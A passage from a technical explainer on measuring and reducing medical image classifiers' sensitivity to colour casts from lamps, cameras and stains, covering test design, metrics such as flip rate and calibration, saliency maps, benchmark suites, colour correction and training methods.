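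For tissue slides, the program should separate the two dyes and recombine them in new amounts or colours. Schoenpflug and colleagues estimated each slide's stain as the median across ten small tiles. They measured a dye's intensity at the 95th percentile of pixels so that a few very dark specks would not distort it. Changing only the intensities or only the stain vectors in each simulation, as they did, makes a loss of accuracy easier to explain.

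Hue rotation is useful only as a stress test. A mild colour cast will probably have little effect on a network that passes a test with wide rotations.

A test of any colour change should include a control run with settings that should alter nothing, such as gains of 1 or a slide's own stain values. This control matters for slides because the program used by Schoenpflug and colleagues also removes nearly all the colour that neither dye accounts for, and this removal could cause part of the difference between an original and a simulated slide. Saving the file can also change an image. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a widely used set of damaged test images. These were saved as lightly compressed JPEGs, so every image also has slight compression damage.

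A robustness test should alter the image before the classifier preprocesses it, because preprocessing may remove part of a colour cast. Vannucci and colleagues built the preprocessing into their network for this reason, so their changes acted on the raw pixel values.

### Set the range from measurements

The flip rate depends on how strong the colour casts are, so a test that uses an arbitrary range of casts can't show how often predictions will flip in a clinic. Testers can measure the clinic's actual range by photographing a grey card with the devices it uses.

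Suppose one phone renders the card with linear values of 0.52, 0.50 and 0.47 for red, green and blue, and another with 0.47, 0.50 and 0.55. Relative to green, the first phone's red and blue are 1.04 and 0.94, and the second's are 0.94 and 1.10. Multiplying the first phone's red values by 0.94 / 1.04 = 0.90 and its blue values by 1.10 / 0.94 = 1.17 makes its pictures resemble the second's. Repeating this calculation for every pair of devices and every examination room gives a list of realistic gains.

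The card should lie beside the skin in an ordinary clinical photograph. A card that fills the frame would make the errors look too small, because a completely grey scene is the only case where the grey-world method always works.

A robustness test should draw the red and blue gains from the list in pairs. Lamps mostly vary between warm and cool, so red and blue usually move in opposite directions. Independent draws would often raise both together, producing a magenta cast that few lamps would cause. Vannucci and colleagues varied their five image properties independently and acknowledge that the properties are probably correlated in real clinics.

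They also describe how hard it is to choose a range without measurements. Very wide ranges create images that nobody could diagnose, while very narrow ones miss the variation that occurs in practice.

Schoenpflug and colleagues based their simulated range on their library of stain colours and intensities for 91 combinations of staining recipe and scanner. They excluded two recipes with overnight haematoxylin as unrealistically dark, then chose the extremes of the rest. The chosen haematoxylin intensities, 0.68 and 3.22, covered nearly the whole range of their test slides, which was 0.57 to 3.10. They advise laboratories to record the stain of their own slides over time and test models at the extremes of the recorded range.

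### Score every image before and after

The test runs the classifier on each original image and each altered version, and saves every score. Averages alone are not enough, because most of the useful measures compare scores between versions of the same image.

A colour cast with fixed luminance has only two settings, the red gain and the blue gain. Testing every combination of nine values for each gives 81 versions per image, or 81,000 predictions for 1,000 images. A laptop can handle this, since Vannucci and colleagues ran nearly 1.7 million predictions on one. Because there are only two settings, this grid also comes close to finding the worst realistic cast for each image without an adversarial search.

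A robustness test should set the decision threshold on the original images and keep it fixed for every colour cast. Choosing a new threshold for each cast would hide colour sensitivity that matters in a clinic, where the threshold stays the same when the lighting changes.

### How can AUC stay the same while more cancers are missed?

Suppose a classifier's scores follow a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 for diseased cases, and mean −1 and standard deviation 1 for healthy ones. Scores above 0 count as diseased. The classes are two standard deviations apart, so by the earlier Gaussian formula

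AUC = Φ(2 / √2) = 0.92

If a colour cast lowers every score by 0.5, the ranking and AUC stay the same, but sensitivity, the share of diseased cases that the classifier catches, drops from Φ(1) to Φ(0.5).

| Measure | Original colours | With the cast |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Sensitivity | 84% | 69% |
| Specificity | 84% | 93% |
| Diseased cases that change class | – | 15% |
| Healthy cases that change class | – | 9% |
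| Accuracy if half the patients have the disease | 84% | 81% |
| Accuracy if a tenth have it | 84% | 91% |

The results are most misleading in the last row, where the disease is rare. The cast raises accuracy by 7 points even though the classifier misses almost twice as many diseased patients. A test that reported only accuracy and AUC would make the cast look harmless or even beneficial.

Mixing altered and original images in one test set does little to reveal colour sensitivity. AUC falls only from 0.921 to 0.915 if the colour cast affects a random half of the images, but it falls to 0.86 if the cast affects all the diseased cases and none of the healthy ones.

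The cast also makes the classifier's probabilities wrong. If half of all cases are diseased, the correct log-odds of disease for an original score x are 2x. An image that scores 0 with the cast would have scored 0.5 without it, so its correct log-odds are 1. The classifier outputs a 50 per cent chance of disease when the true chance is 73 per cent.

Something similar happened in a test of *MultiDentNet*, a system for screening dental conditions and mouth lesions. When the researchers made the lesion images 20 per cent brighter, AUC fell from 0.995 to 0.947, which is still high. But accuracy fell from 95.7 to 87.9 per cent, so errors almost tripled, and the Brier score rose from 0.031 to 0.127. Increasing contrast by 20 per cent gave a slightly higher AUC than brightening did (0.957) but a lower accuracy (83.6 per cent). The confidence intervals overlap, but the results illustrate that which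 change looks worse can depend on the measure.

### Which results should a test report?

No single number is enough. Each of the following measures can miss a problem that another one reveals:

| Measure | What it reveals | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in score, with its sign | A cast that pushes most scores one way | Opposite changes that cancel out |
| Average size of the change, ignoring sign | How unstable the scores are | Whether any decision changes |
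| Flip rate for each class | Decisions that change | Whether the new decision is better or worse |
| Sensitivity and specificity | The effect on patients as a group | Individual flips that offset one another |
| Calibration | Probabilities that are too high or too low | Errors in opposite directions that cancel out |
| Worst case within the measured range | Failures under a plausible lamp | How often that lamp occurs |

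The flip rate counts corrected mistakes as well as new ones, so it helps to sort images into four groups, as Young and colleagues did: those whose predictions were consistently correct, were consistently wrong, went from correct to wrong, or went from wrong to correct.

Hendrycks and Dietterich calculate a network's flip rate by dividing how often its predictions change by how often AlexNet's do. They report a flip rate of 62 per cent for ResNet-50 under changing brightness. AlexNet's predictions changed 4.9 per cent of the time, so ResNet-50's changed about 3 per cent of the time. They count changes between neighbouring frames of a gradually brightening sequence, not between each frame and the original.

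A classifier may be badly calibrated before anyone changes the colours. Young and colleagues adjusted their network's probabilities on one set of images and expected 90.7 per cent accuracy on photographs from the veterans' hospital, but the actual accuracy was 77.2 per cent. A robustness test should therefore measure calibration error before and after a colour shift, because only the increase is evidence of colour sensitivity.

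Schoenpflug and colleagues measured robustness only by the range of AUC, and they suggest studying the stability of scores and calibration in future work. They have released their 300 trained models and the results, so other researchers could measure both now.

A test on too few images also gives an imprecise estimate. Estimating a flip rate of 15 per cent to within 5 percentage points takes about 200 patients. If patients contribute several images each, the margin of error should be calculated by resampling patients rather than images, because images of the same person tend to change class together.

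### Ask clinicians to diagnose the altered images

The test assumes that the colour change does not alter the correct diagnosis. A strong colour cast may hide the redness or the blue-grey area that a dermatologist needs to see, in which case the classifier should become less certain.

In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks to Common Corruptions*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2022) took three cervical-cell images and three lymph-node images and altered each in 45 ways, including changes in hue, saturation and brightness. Experts correctly recognised 127 of the 135 altered cervical-cell images and 118 of the 135 altered lymph-node images. They judged 130 of the cervical-cell images and 127 of the lymph-node images likely to occur in practice.

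The experts failed on 13 per cent of the lymph-node images, so a classifier's mistakes on those images would be weak evidence of a fault. The figures combine colour changes with blur, bubbles and pen marks, and come from only three originals per collection. A colour test needs its own check with more patients.

Each clinician should see only one version of an image, since anyone who has seen the original may remember the diagnosis. Some of the images should be unaltered, because clinicians make mistakes on those too. Even if they diagnose 60 altered images without error, the true failure rate could be as high as 5 per cent. If their accuracy drops under the strongest colour casts, the results for those casts should be reported separately.

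### Compare the simulation with real photographs

A program that simulates a change of lamp or camera may miss some effects of a real change. Photographing the same lesions twice, with the camera on a stand and only the lamp changed, would test this. The repeated photographs in the study by Young and colleagues also differed in angle and magnification, so they can't be used for this test.

A grey card at the edge of both photographs lets a tester measure the actual gains between them. The tester then crops out the card, applies the gains to the first photograph in software and compares its new score with the second photograph's score. If the first photograph scores 0.60, the simulated version 0.50 and the real second photograph 0.48, the simulation has reproduced most of the change. If the second photograph had scored 0.30 instead, something else would be contributing, such as glare or the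 camera's colour styling.

A third photograph, taken with nothing changed, measures ordinary variation between shots. Without it, random noise in the scores could look like an effect of the lamp.

Some evidence suggests that networks' errors on images with simulated changes can predict how well they do at other hospitals. Zhang and colleagues compared networks' errors on a cervical-cell validation set with their errors on images from hospitals that had contributed no training data. The correlation was −0.02 for unaltered validation images and 0.45 for altered ones. For lymph-node tissue, the correlations were 0.37 and 0.51. Each correlation was calculated from only 30 points, and the altered images combined all nine kinds of alteration, so the results give only rough support for testing with altered images in general, and not for testing with colour shifts in particular.

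Testing a classifier on unaltered images from another hospital can miss colour sensitivity completely if the same shortcut works on both hospitals' images, as may have happened with the ear photographs from Chile and Ohio. A colour-shift test avoids this problem because it compares the classifier's predictions for each image and a colour-shifted copy.

### Why don't saliency maps show a tint?

In their audit, DeGrave and colleagues learned little from heat maps called saliency maps. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures, for each pixel, how much the score would change if that pixel changed slightly. It can work well for detecting reliance on a sticker or a ruler, but not on a tint over the whole image.

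If a classifier's score is the average red value of an image with N pixels, shuffling the pixels doesn't change the score. The gradient is 1/N at every pixel, so the gradient map is uniform. Another common method multiplies the gradient by the pixel's value, which marks the reddest areas. On a photograph of a red lesion, this second map would highlight the lesion, and a doctor might wrongly conclude that the classifier had detected it.

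Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested saliency maps and two other kinds of explanation on networks they had deliberately trained to use a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background as a shortcut. Saliency maps could reveal the tag and the stripes to someone who already knew to look for them, but did less well with the blur, which, like a tint, is easy to overlook.

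They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to judge whether networks were fit for use. None of the explanations helped participants who had not heard about the shortcuts. Only one method helped those who had heard about them, and only when the shortcuts were visible. This method measures how strongly a network responds to a concept the user names in advance.

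Adebayo and colleagues tested which networks used a shortcut by adding it to images and measuring the flip rate, the share of images whose prediction switched to the class associated with the shortcut. They classed a network as dependent on the shortcut if more than 85 per cent switched. Although their study was about explanations, it relied on altering images to find out what the networks had learned.

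Saliency maps can also mark features that don't help to predict the label. *Feature salience* (2026) describes networks trained on pictures of cats and dogs, some with a translucent watermark. In one version, the watermark appeared on 80 per cent of dogs and 20 per cent of cats. In another, it appeared on half of each, so it couldn't help to tell them apart. The researchers found that the explanations depended on how much a feature stood out, not on how informative it was. A faint, even tint doesn't stand out, so a saliency map is unlikely to mark it even when it is informative.

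Standard tests of saliency methods would not expose this weakness. The test in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) adds a known feature to images and checks whether the saliency map marks it. The feature has to be confined to one part of the image, but a tint covers the whole image, so there is no correct region to mark.

The gradient does contain the missing information, but adding it up is more useful than drawing it. Sengupta and Anastasio (2026), in *Input-Dependent Fisher Information for Local Sensitivity Analysis of Medical Image Classifiers*, derive how much a small change δ to the pixels alters a classifier's predicted probabilities. With two classes, the change is approximately

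½ × p(1 − p) × (δ · ∇s)²

Here p is the predicted probability of disease, s is the difference between the network's raw scores for the two classes, and ∇s is the gradient of s. The result is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ.

An even tint adds the same amount to every red value, and likewise for green and blue. If the three amounts are t_R, t_G and t_B, then

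δ · ∇s = t_R × G_R + t_G × G_G + t_B × G_B

where G_R is the sum of the gradient over all red values, and G_G and G_B are the sums for green and blue. Three sums therefore describe the classifier's response to every slight tint, and the tint that raises the score fastest has its three amounts in the proportions G_R : G_G : G_B. In the red-average classifier, G_R is 1 and the other two are 0.

Sengupta and Anastasio apply their formula to all possible changes to an image, and the most effective change is usually a complicated pattern of pixels. Restricting the formula to tints is a quick way to decide which colour casts to try first. The formula is an approximation that holds only for small changes, so it can't replace scoring images under casts of realistic strength.

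### Do standard test suites include colour casts?

The best-known robustness suites do not detect colour sensitivity. ImageNet-C applies 15 kinds of damage to images, each at five strengths: three kinds of noise, four of blur, snow, frost, fog, and changes in brightness, contrast, shape, resolution and compression. Hendrycks and Dietterich include changes in saturation only among four extra kinds of damage, meant for developing a model before the main test. Changing saturation would not replace a test of white-balance errors, because it makes colours stronger or weaker but leaves grey surfaces grey.

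*MedMNIST-C* (Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig, 2024) adapted the idea to 12 medical datasets, with damage chosen to suit each kind of image. Its colour category raises and lowers brightness and contrast in images of skin lesions. In images of stained tissue and blood cells, it also changes saturation. The researchers' university, Bamberg, lists the suite's colour changes as brightness, contrast, saturation and gamma. None of these changes tints a white object, so a good score in this category is not evidence that a classifier can tolerate a different lamp.

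Maron, Schlager and colleagues (2021) present a robustness benchmark for skin-lesion classifiers in *A benchmark for neural network robustness in skin cancer classification*. Before relying on any such benchmark, a developer should check whether it tests a colour cast over the whole image.

The pathology suite by Zhang and colleagues includes hue changes, and the results suggest that a suite without them would miss an important weakness. On lymph-node tissue, AlexNet's error rate was 14.9 per cent on clean images, 21.0 per cent on compressed images and 38.5 per cent on images with altered hue. The suite changes hue in the HSV colour space, so this is a stress test rather than a simulation of the colour shifts caused by a scanner or dye.

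Adding a colour cast to a test suite would do little good if users looked only at the average error rate. With 16 kinds of damage, a cast that raised the error rate by 32 percentage points would raise the average by only 2 points. Both ImageNet-C and MedMNIST-C also divide a network's errors by AlexNet's, which is convenient for ranking networks but doesn't give the number of patients affected.

Some developers add their own colour changes to robustness tests. In tests of the classifier introduced in *MedMamba* (2024), a change in colour temperature lowered accuracy on blood-cell images from the BloodMNIST dataset from 98.4 to 95.1 per cent. This tripled the error rate and was the most harmful of the changes tried on those images. The MedMNIST-C suite includes BloodMNIST but does not test changes in colour temperature.

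Other developers test only brightness, contrast and noise. *An explainable dual-modal diagnostic model for coronary artery disease* describes a classifier that uses pictures of the tongue and face. Its AUC stayed between 0.893 and 0.900 when the researchers changed brightness and contrast by up to 20 per cent and when they added noise, and they concluded that lighting did not significantly affect performance. But they did not test warmer or cooler light, which would change the apparent colour of the tongue and face.

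## Can training or colour correction remove the sensitivity?

Training and colour correction can greatly reduce a classifier's sensitivity to colour, but the methods tested so far either leave some sensitivity or have a drawback. The drawback is often that the classifier also loses some of the colour information that doctors use for diagnosis. Developers can correct each image before classifying it, vary the colours of the training images, or change the network and what it learns from.

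### Estimating the light from the picture

Colour constancy algorithms estimate the colour of the light from the image and divide it out. The simplest is grey world. Researchers often use a more general version, shades of grey, for dermoscopy images. *Supervised Saliency Map Driven Segmentation of the Lesions in Dermoscopic Images* (2017) gives its estimate for colour channel c as

e_c = (1/k) × (average of I_c^p over all pixels)^(1/p)

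I_c is a pixel's value in that channel, and k scales the three estimates so that their squares add up to 1. The exponent p controls how much bright pixels count. *Optimizing vitiligo diagnosis with ResNet and Swin transformer deep learning models* explains that p = 1 gives grey world, while an infinite p uses only the brightest value in each channel. That study and *A Reproducible and Explainable Deep Learning Framework for Dermoscopic Image Analysis* both set p to 6.

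A large red lesion misleads these methods because they attribute its redness to the light. Suppose white light falls on the skin from the earlier examples, with linear values of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.22, and on an inflamed lesion with values of 0.45, 0.12 and 0.10. The lesion has 3.75 times as much red as green. The table shows that ratio after correction:

| Method | Lesion fills 10% of the image | Lesion fills 60% of the image |
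|---|---|---|
| Grey world (p = 1) | 2.14 | 1.53 |
| Shades of grey (p = 6) | 2.23 | 2.04 |

Both methods remove much of the redness. A network trained on corrected images could adapt to this if the loss were the same in every image. Variation in the loss is a more serious problem. Under grey world, the same lesion looks less red in a closer photograph. Setting p to 6 reduces this variation here because the skin is brighter than the lesion and dominates the estimate.

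*Adaptive Gray World-Based Color Normalization of Thin Blood Film Images* (2016) describes a partial solution, which replaces grey as the assumed average colour with the average colour of reference images taken under a known light. Applied to skin images, this would keep skin's usual colour on average, but a large lesion would still distort the estimate of the light's colour.

*Improving Dermoscopy Image Classification Using Color Constancy* (Barata, Celebi and Marques, 2015) tested four colour constancy algorithms on dermoscopy images from several sources. Correction raised the classifier's sensitivity from 71.0 to 79.7 per cent and its specificity from 55.2 to 76 per cent. But the classifier's only features were histograms of red, green and blue, so a network that also uses shape may gain less.

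Results from the digestive tract are less encouraging. In *MAGE*, Jun, Woo and colleagues (2026) cite recent work in which colour correction did not consistently improve detection and sometimes increased false positives.

A neural network can also learn to correct colour. *Impact of artificial intelligence based color constancy* reports a trial of one such network, DermoCC-GAN, with three dermatologists. They rated the corrected dermoscopy images as better overall and diagnosed them more accurately. Three readers are too few for a firm conclusion, and an image that helps a doctor may not help a classifier.

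### Calibrating with known colours

Photographing known colours makes it possible to calculate a colour correction instead of guessing it. *Hair Segmentation and Skin Characterization on Macroscopic Dermatological Images for Laser Treatment* (2026) reports a correction derived from photographs of 30 colour patches, taken with the same camera and lighting as the skin images. The correction reduced the mean colour error from 26.20 to 4.58.

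This works well for a device with its own fixed lamp. A phone used in different rooms would need a reference card in every picture. The researchers wanted to measure skin tone and hair colour, so their result shows how accurate the colours were, not how stable a diagnosis would be.

### Matching every image to a target

The laser-treatment study used a method called colour transfer, which gives one image the colour statistics of another. Doerrich, Di Salvo and colleagues (2026), in *Simple, Safe, and Overlooked*, apply it to the red, green and blue channels separately:

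x′ = (x − μ_image) × (σ_target / σ_image) + μ_target

Here x is a pixel's value, μ is the channel's mean and σ is its standard deviation. Matching every image to the same target gives them all practically the same channel means and standard deviations, so a colour-only classifier based on those numbers would have an AUC of about 0.5.

Colour matching gives an image the target's average colour, whether the original differences came from the lamp or the disease. It would do this even to an eardrum that infection had reddened evenly, so it is risky when the overall colour of the image is a sign of disease.

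Stain normalisation, the equivalent for tissue slides, can also erase useful colours. In *The Importance of Stain Normalization in Colorectal Tissue Classification with Convolutional Networks* (2017), Ciompi, Geessink and colleagues trained a network on 74 rectal-cancer slides and tested it on bowel images from another source. Normalising only the test images raised accuracy from 51.0 to 75.6 per cent, and normalising both sets raised it to 79.7 per cent. Normalising only the training images lowered accuracy to 45.7 per cent, because the network then learned from even less colour variation.

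A second normalisation method was almost as accurate on the test images, at 74.0 per cent, but removed the characteristic red of blood cells. This loss is hard to detect from the small difference in overall accuracy, so developers should inspect normalised images of each tissue type.

### Varying the colours during training

Colour augmentation alters the training images and leaves the test image unchanged. Its results in the earlier examples were mixed. It recovered most of the accuracy that Afifi and Brown's networks lost on raw photographs, but Du-Harpur and colleagues' search still succeeded two-thirds as often after retraining as before.

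The evidence is strongest for tissue slides. In *Quantifying the effects of data augmentation and stain color normalization*, Tellez, Litjens and colleagues (2019) trained 760 networks on slides from one Dutch hospital for four tasks, including finding tumours in lymph nodes and distinguishing types of bowel tissue. One kind of colour augmentation separated the two dyes in the image, randomly changed the amount of each and recombined them.

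The table averages the AUCs over nine test sets with different staining. All the networks also trained with random rotations, blur, brightness and contrast.

| Preparation of the images | Random dye changes in training | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 0.72 |
| Normalisation by separating the dyes | No | 0.87 |
| Greyscale | No | 0.94 |
| None | Yes | 0.95 |
| Normalisation by a neural network | Yes | 0.95 |

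Randomly varying the dye colours in the training images raised the network's AUC from 0.18 to 0.97 on lymph node images from one hospital. Without that variation, the hospital's unfamiliar colours made the network usually score healthy tissue as more likely to be tumour than actual tumour tissue.

Random dye changes worked about as well as random changes in hue and saturation. As in Afifi and Brown's test, varying the colours at all mattered more than imitating a real cause exactly. Training with varied colours reduced performance on the training hospital's own slides by less than 1 per cent on average. The alternative, normalising the colours, took between 22 minutes and more than 3 hours for a large slide.

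Ciompi and colleagues concluded that normalisation was necessary, but they augmented their training data only with rotations. Normalisation adds much less when a network has already trained on varied colours.

Doerrich and colleagues used colour transfer as augmentation, in a method they call Colorist. During training, each image has a 30 per cent chance of receiving the colour statistics of another, randomly chosen training image. The second image may have a different diagnosis, which weakens the link between overall colour and label.

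Mean balanced accuracy over eight benchmarks was 0.58 with Colorist, 0.55 with ordinary random colour changes and 0.45 without augmentation. Colorist's advantage over random colour changes came entirely from two benchmarks. In one, the test slides had a different type of stain from the training slides (0.87 against 0.71). In the other, the networks classified blood cells after training on bone-marrow cells (0.46 against 0.36). On the remaining benchmarks, the two methods were about equal or Colorist did slightly worse.

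Colorist performed poorly on skin images. With training on light skin and testing on the darkest skin, it scored 0.40 on three classes from Fitzpatrick17k (chance is 0.33) and 0.50 on two classes from DDI (chance is 0.50). These tests change the patients as well as the colours, so they can't show whether augmentation protects a skin classifier from a change in lighting.

### Building colour shifts into the network

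Another approach is to build the response to a colour shift into the network's structure. A network f is invariant to a colour shift T if shifting an image x leaves the output unchanged, so that f(Tx) = f(x). It is equivariant if the shift changes the output in a known way, T′, so that f(Tx) = T′f(x).

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe colour-equivariant networks in *A Hypertoroidal Covering for Perfect Color Equivariance*. One version makes four copies of an image, with hues rotated by 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, and applies the same filters to each. Rotating the original image's hues by 90° only changes the order of the copies. The last layer pools all four, so these rotations don't change the classification.

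Such a network can still use colour differences within an image. A blue patch on pink skin still differs in hue from the skin after any hue rotation, because every pixel's hue changes by the same angle. Greyscale conversion would remove that difference.

Saturation is harder to handle because it has a minimum and a maximum, and a shift past either end loses information. The researchers avoid this loss by placing the values on a circle, where saturation rises to its maximum and then falls again. The equivariance is "perfect" only for shifts along this circle, but a lamp or dye does not change an image in this way.

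On Camelyon17, a collection of lymph-node slides from five hospitals, an ordinary ResNet-50 had an error rate of 28.9 per cent. Making the network equivariant to hue lowered the error only to 27.5 per cent, but making it equivariant to saturation lowered it to 12.1 per cent, probably because saturation varied unevenly across the collection. Handling hue, saturation and brightness together gave a higher error than saturation alone, 20.0 per cent, partly because it needed more copies, which left room for fewer filters in a network of the same size. A developer would therefore need to know which property varies between hospitals before choosing a version.

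Simple augmentation may work just as well. In the Colorist study, a network trained with ordinary random colour changes reached a balanced accuracy of 0.94 on an unseen hospital from Camelyon17. This isn't directly comparable with the results from Yang, Xu and colleagues, who used a different network and did not include augmentation in their Camelyon17 comparison.

Colour-equivariant networks also need more computation and can be less accurate when colours hardly change. On unaltered photographs of pets, the saturation version had an error rate of 35.5 per cent, compared with 31.5 per cent for the ordinary network.

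### Learning from a greyscale teacher

Jun and colleagues wanted a network to rely more on shape without losing colour completely. Its task was to distinguish adenoma, a benign growth that can become cancerous, from cancer in stomach endoscopy images. They first trained a teacher network on greyscale images with everything outside the growth blacked out. They then trained a second network, the student, on the full colour images.

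The student learned from the correct labels, the teacher's probabilities and the teacher's attention map, which marks the regions that most activate the network. In the main version, the teacher's probabilities had three times the weight of the labels. The student classifies new images without the teacher, so a doctor does not have to outline the growth.

The student had an AUC of 0.786 on images from 181 test patients, while the best competing method reached 0.750. Removing colour from the teacher's training images accounted for less than half of that gain, since the student still reached 0.775 with a teacher trained on the same cropped images in colour. When the student itself was given greyscale images, its AUC fell to 0.712, so colour contributed a good deal to the diagnosis.

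The student also kept more of its performance under hue rotation than an ordinary network did. The version that learned only from the teacher, without labels, was the most stable, but Jun and colleagues gave the labels some weight to improve accuracy. Kihara and colleagues made a similar compromise with their event-camera teacher.

### Adding a map of blood

A network can also receive colour in a form that reflects the biology. Yang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Time Optical Priors for Wireless Capsule Endoscopy Classification*, did this for pictures from a swallowed camera. Haemoglobin, the red pigment in blood, absorbs green and blue light more strongly than red. They therefore calculated

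H = R / (R + G + B)

at every pixel and turned it into an estimated probability of blood. They then reduced the estimate towards the edge of the frame, where the capsule's lamp is weaker. The network received this map and a map of the lamp's brightness along with the normal image.

The average AUC across 11 classes rose from 0.760 to 0.783, and about 60 per cent of the gain remained on a dataset that included another manufacturer's capsules. For lymphangiectasia, a swelling of the lymph vessels, the AUC rose from 0.238 to 0.337. Both values are below 0.5, the level expected by chance, so the network still tended to score images with the condition lower than images without it.

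The network kept 91 per cent of the gain when both maps were set to zero after training. The maps had mainly changed what the network learned from the original image, so a clinic could leave them out once training was finished.

None of this protects against a colour cast. H stays the same if all three channels brighten equally, but the white-balance error in the earlier skin example would raise it from 0.49 to 0.55, as if there were more blood. The researchers tested robustness to compression, brightness and noise, but not to a colour cast. A capsule carries its own lamp, though, so its lighting varies less than the lighting in phone photos.

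### Pairing images of the same tissue

SPECTRA, the method introduced in *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance*, uses paired images to determine which differences a tissue model should ignore. From PLISM, it takes image tiles of the same 900 places under two combinations of stain and scanner. For each tile, the model has to pick out the matching place among the 900 tiles from the other combination. Training minimises

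L = −log [exp(s_match / 0.07) / Σ_j exp(s_j / 0.07)]

where s_j is the similarity between the tile's embedding and that of candidate j. All the candidates share one stain and scanner, so the model can't find the match by recognising the equipment. This simplified formula leaves out extra weights for tiles from similar tissue.

The training adjusts only added weights, equivalent to less than 5 per cent of the model. It raised the robustness index of all seven foundation models tested, from 0.470 to 0.836 for Phikon-v2 and from 0.861 to 0.909 for Virchow2. These gains are somewhat optimistic because the researchers used the same index to decide when to stop training. But average AUC also rose for every model, by 0.009 to 0.038, on a separate set of 38 classification tasks.

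However, performance fell on some tasks. On one set of images from The Cancer Genome Atlas, scores fell in 20 of 21 comparisons, by 5.0 points on average. Calibration also worsened for four of the seven models.

The models may have scored lower because they stopped using each institution's colours as a shortcut, which would be a good sign. But the training may also have removed real biological information, since PLISM's neighbouring slices are not identical. The researchers could not distinguish the two explanations. Testing on institutions left out of the classifier's training would help to separate them, because a model that had lost only a shortcut should do no worse there.

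### When does ignoring colour discard the diagnosis?

A classifier's prediction should not change when only the equipment alters the colour, as when two scanners photograph the same slide, but the classifier should still use colour if the disease affects it. *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka, 2026) illustrates this difference in a controlled robot experiment.

A robot had to pick up a red or a blue ball, as instructed. Its standard control model succeeded in 78.8 per cent of 80 trials under normal light and 21.3 per cent under a disruptive coloured spotlight. Another version, trained with random changes in brightness, saturation and other properties, including hue rotations of up to 180°, succeeded only 48.8 per cent of the time under normal light. Failures from grasping the wrong colour rose from 2 to 37.

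Large hue rotations can turn a red ball blue while the instruction is still to choose the red one, so colour stops being useful during training. A robot that chose between the balls at random would succeed about half the time, close to the observed rate. When the researchers kept hue fixed and varied the other properties, the robot succeeded in 95.0 per cent of trials under normal light and 88.8 per cent under the spotlight. With a second control model, the differences under normal light were too small to be conclusive.

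The colour changes used in training a medical classifier should match the range that the actual equipment produces. Keeping the hue fixed would not suit such a classifier, because a wrong white balance slightly changes the hue of skin.

The Gaussian model from earlier gives a rough idea of how the range matters. Suppose redness, x, is d standard deviations higher on average in diseased cases, and training adds random casts with a standard deviation of a, in the same units. The best estimate from redness alone becomes

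ln(p / (1 − p)) = d × (x − d/2) / (1 + a²)

With a = 1, redness counts half as much as before. If d = 1, a cast of half a standard deviation raises a probability from 50 to 56 per cent instead of 62 per cent. With a = 3, redness counts only a tenth as much as before. Training with casts much stronger than those in the clinic therefore discards more of the diagnostic signal than necessary.

Watanabe and colleagues also tested for this loss with greyscale images. On one set of simulated tasks, switching to greyscale reduced the standard model's success rate from 89.4 to 10.0 per cent, while the rate for the model trained with hue rotations stayed at about 90 per cent. If a medical classifier trained with colour augmentation does as well in greyscale as in colour, it has probably stopped using colour.

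The effect of removing colour depends on the task. Greyscale reduced performance only slightly on the tissue tasks tested by Tellez and colleagues, but considerably more on stomach images. In the Colorist study, greyscale training lowered balanced accuracy on one blood-cell benchmark from 0.31 to 0.10, but raised it from 0.16 to 0.41 on another. Developers should therefore measure what colour contributes to each task before suppressing it.

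Measuring the lesion's colour relative to the surrounding skin can preserve local signs while cancelling much of the effect of lighting. *Automatic Detection of Blue-White Veil and Related Structures in Dermoscopy Images* (2010) uses such measurements to find the veil, a hazy blue area that can indicate melanoma. If L and S are the linear values of lesion and skin in one channel and the light multiplies both by g, then

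(g × L) / (g × S) = L / S

so the light cancels out. A blue area remains bluer than the skin under any ordinary lamp, and differences in skin tone between patients matter less too.

But this method fails when the disease also changes the surrounding skin. If a rash reddens everything in the frame, the ratio stays close to 1 and doesn't capture the redness. A warm lamp on healthy skin can produce the same pixels, so training can't make up for a missing colour card.
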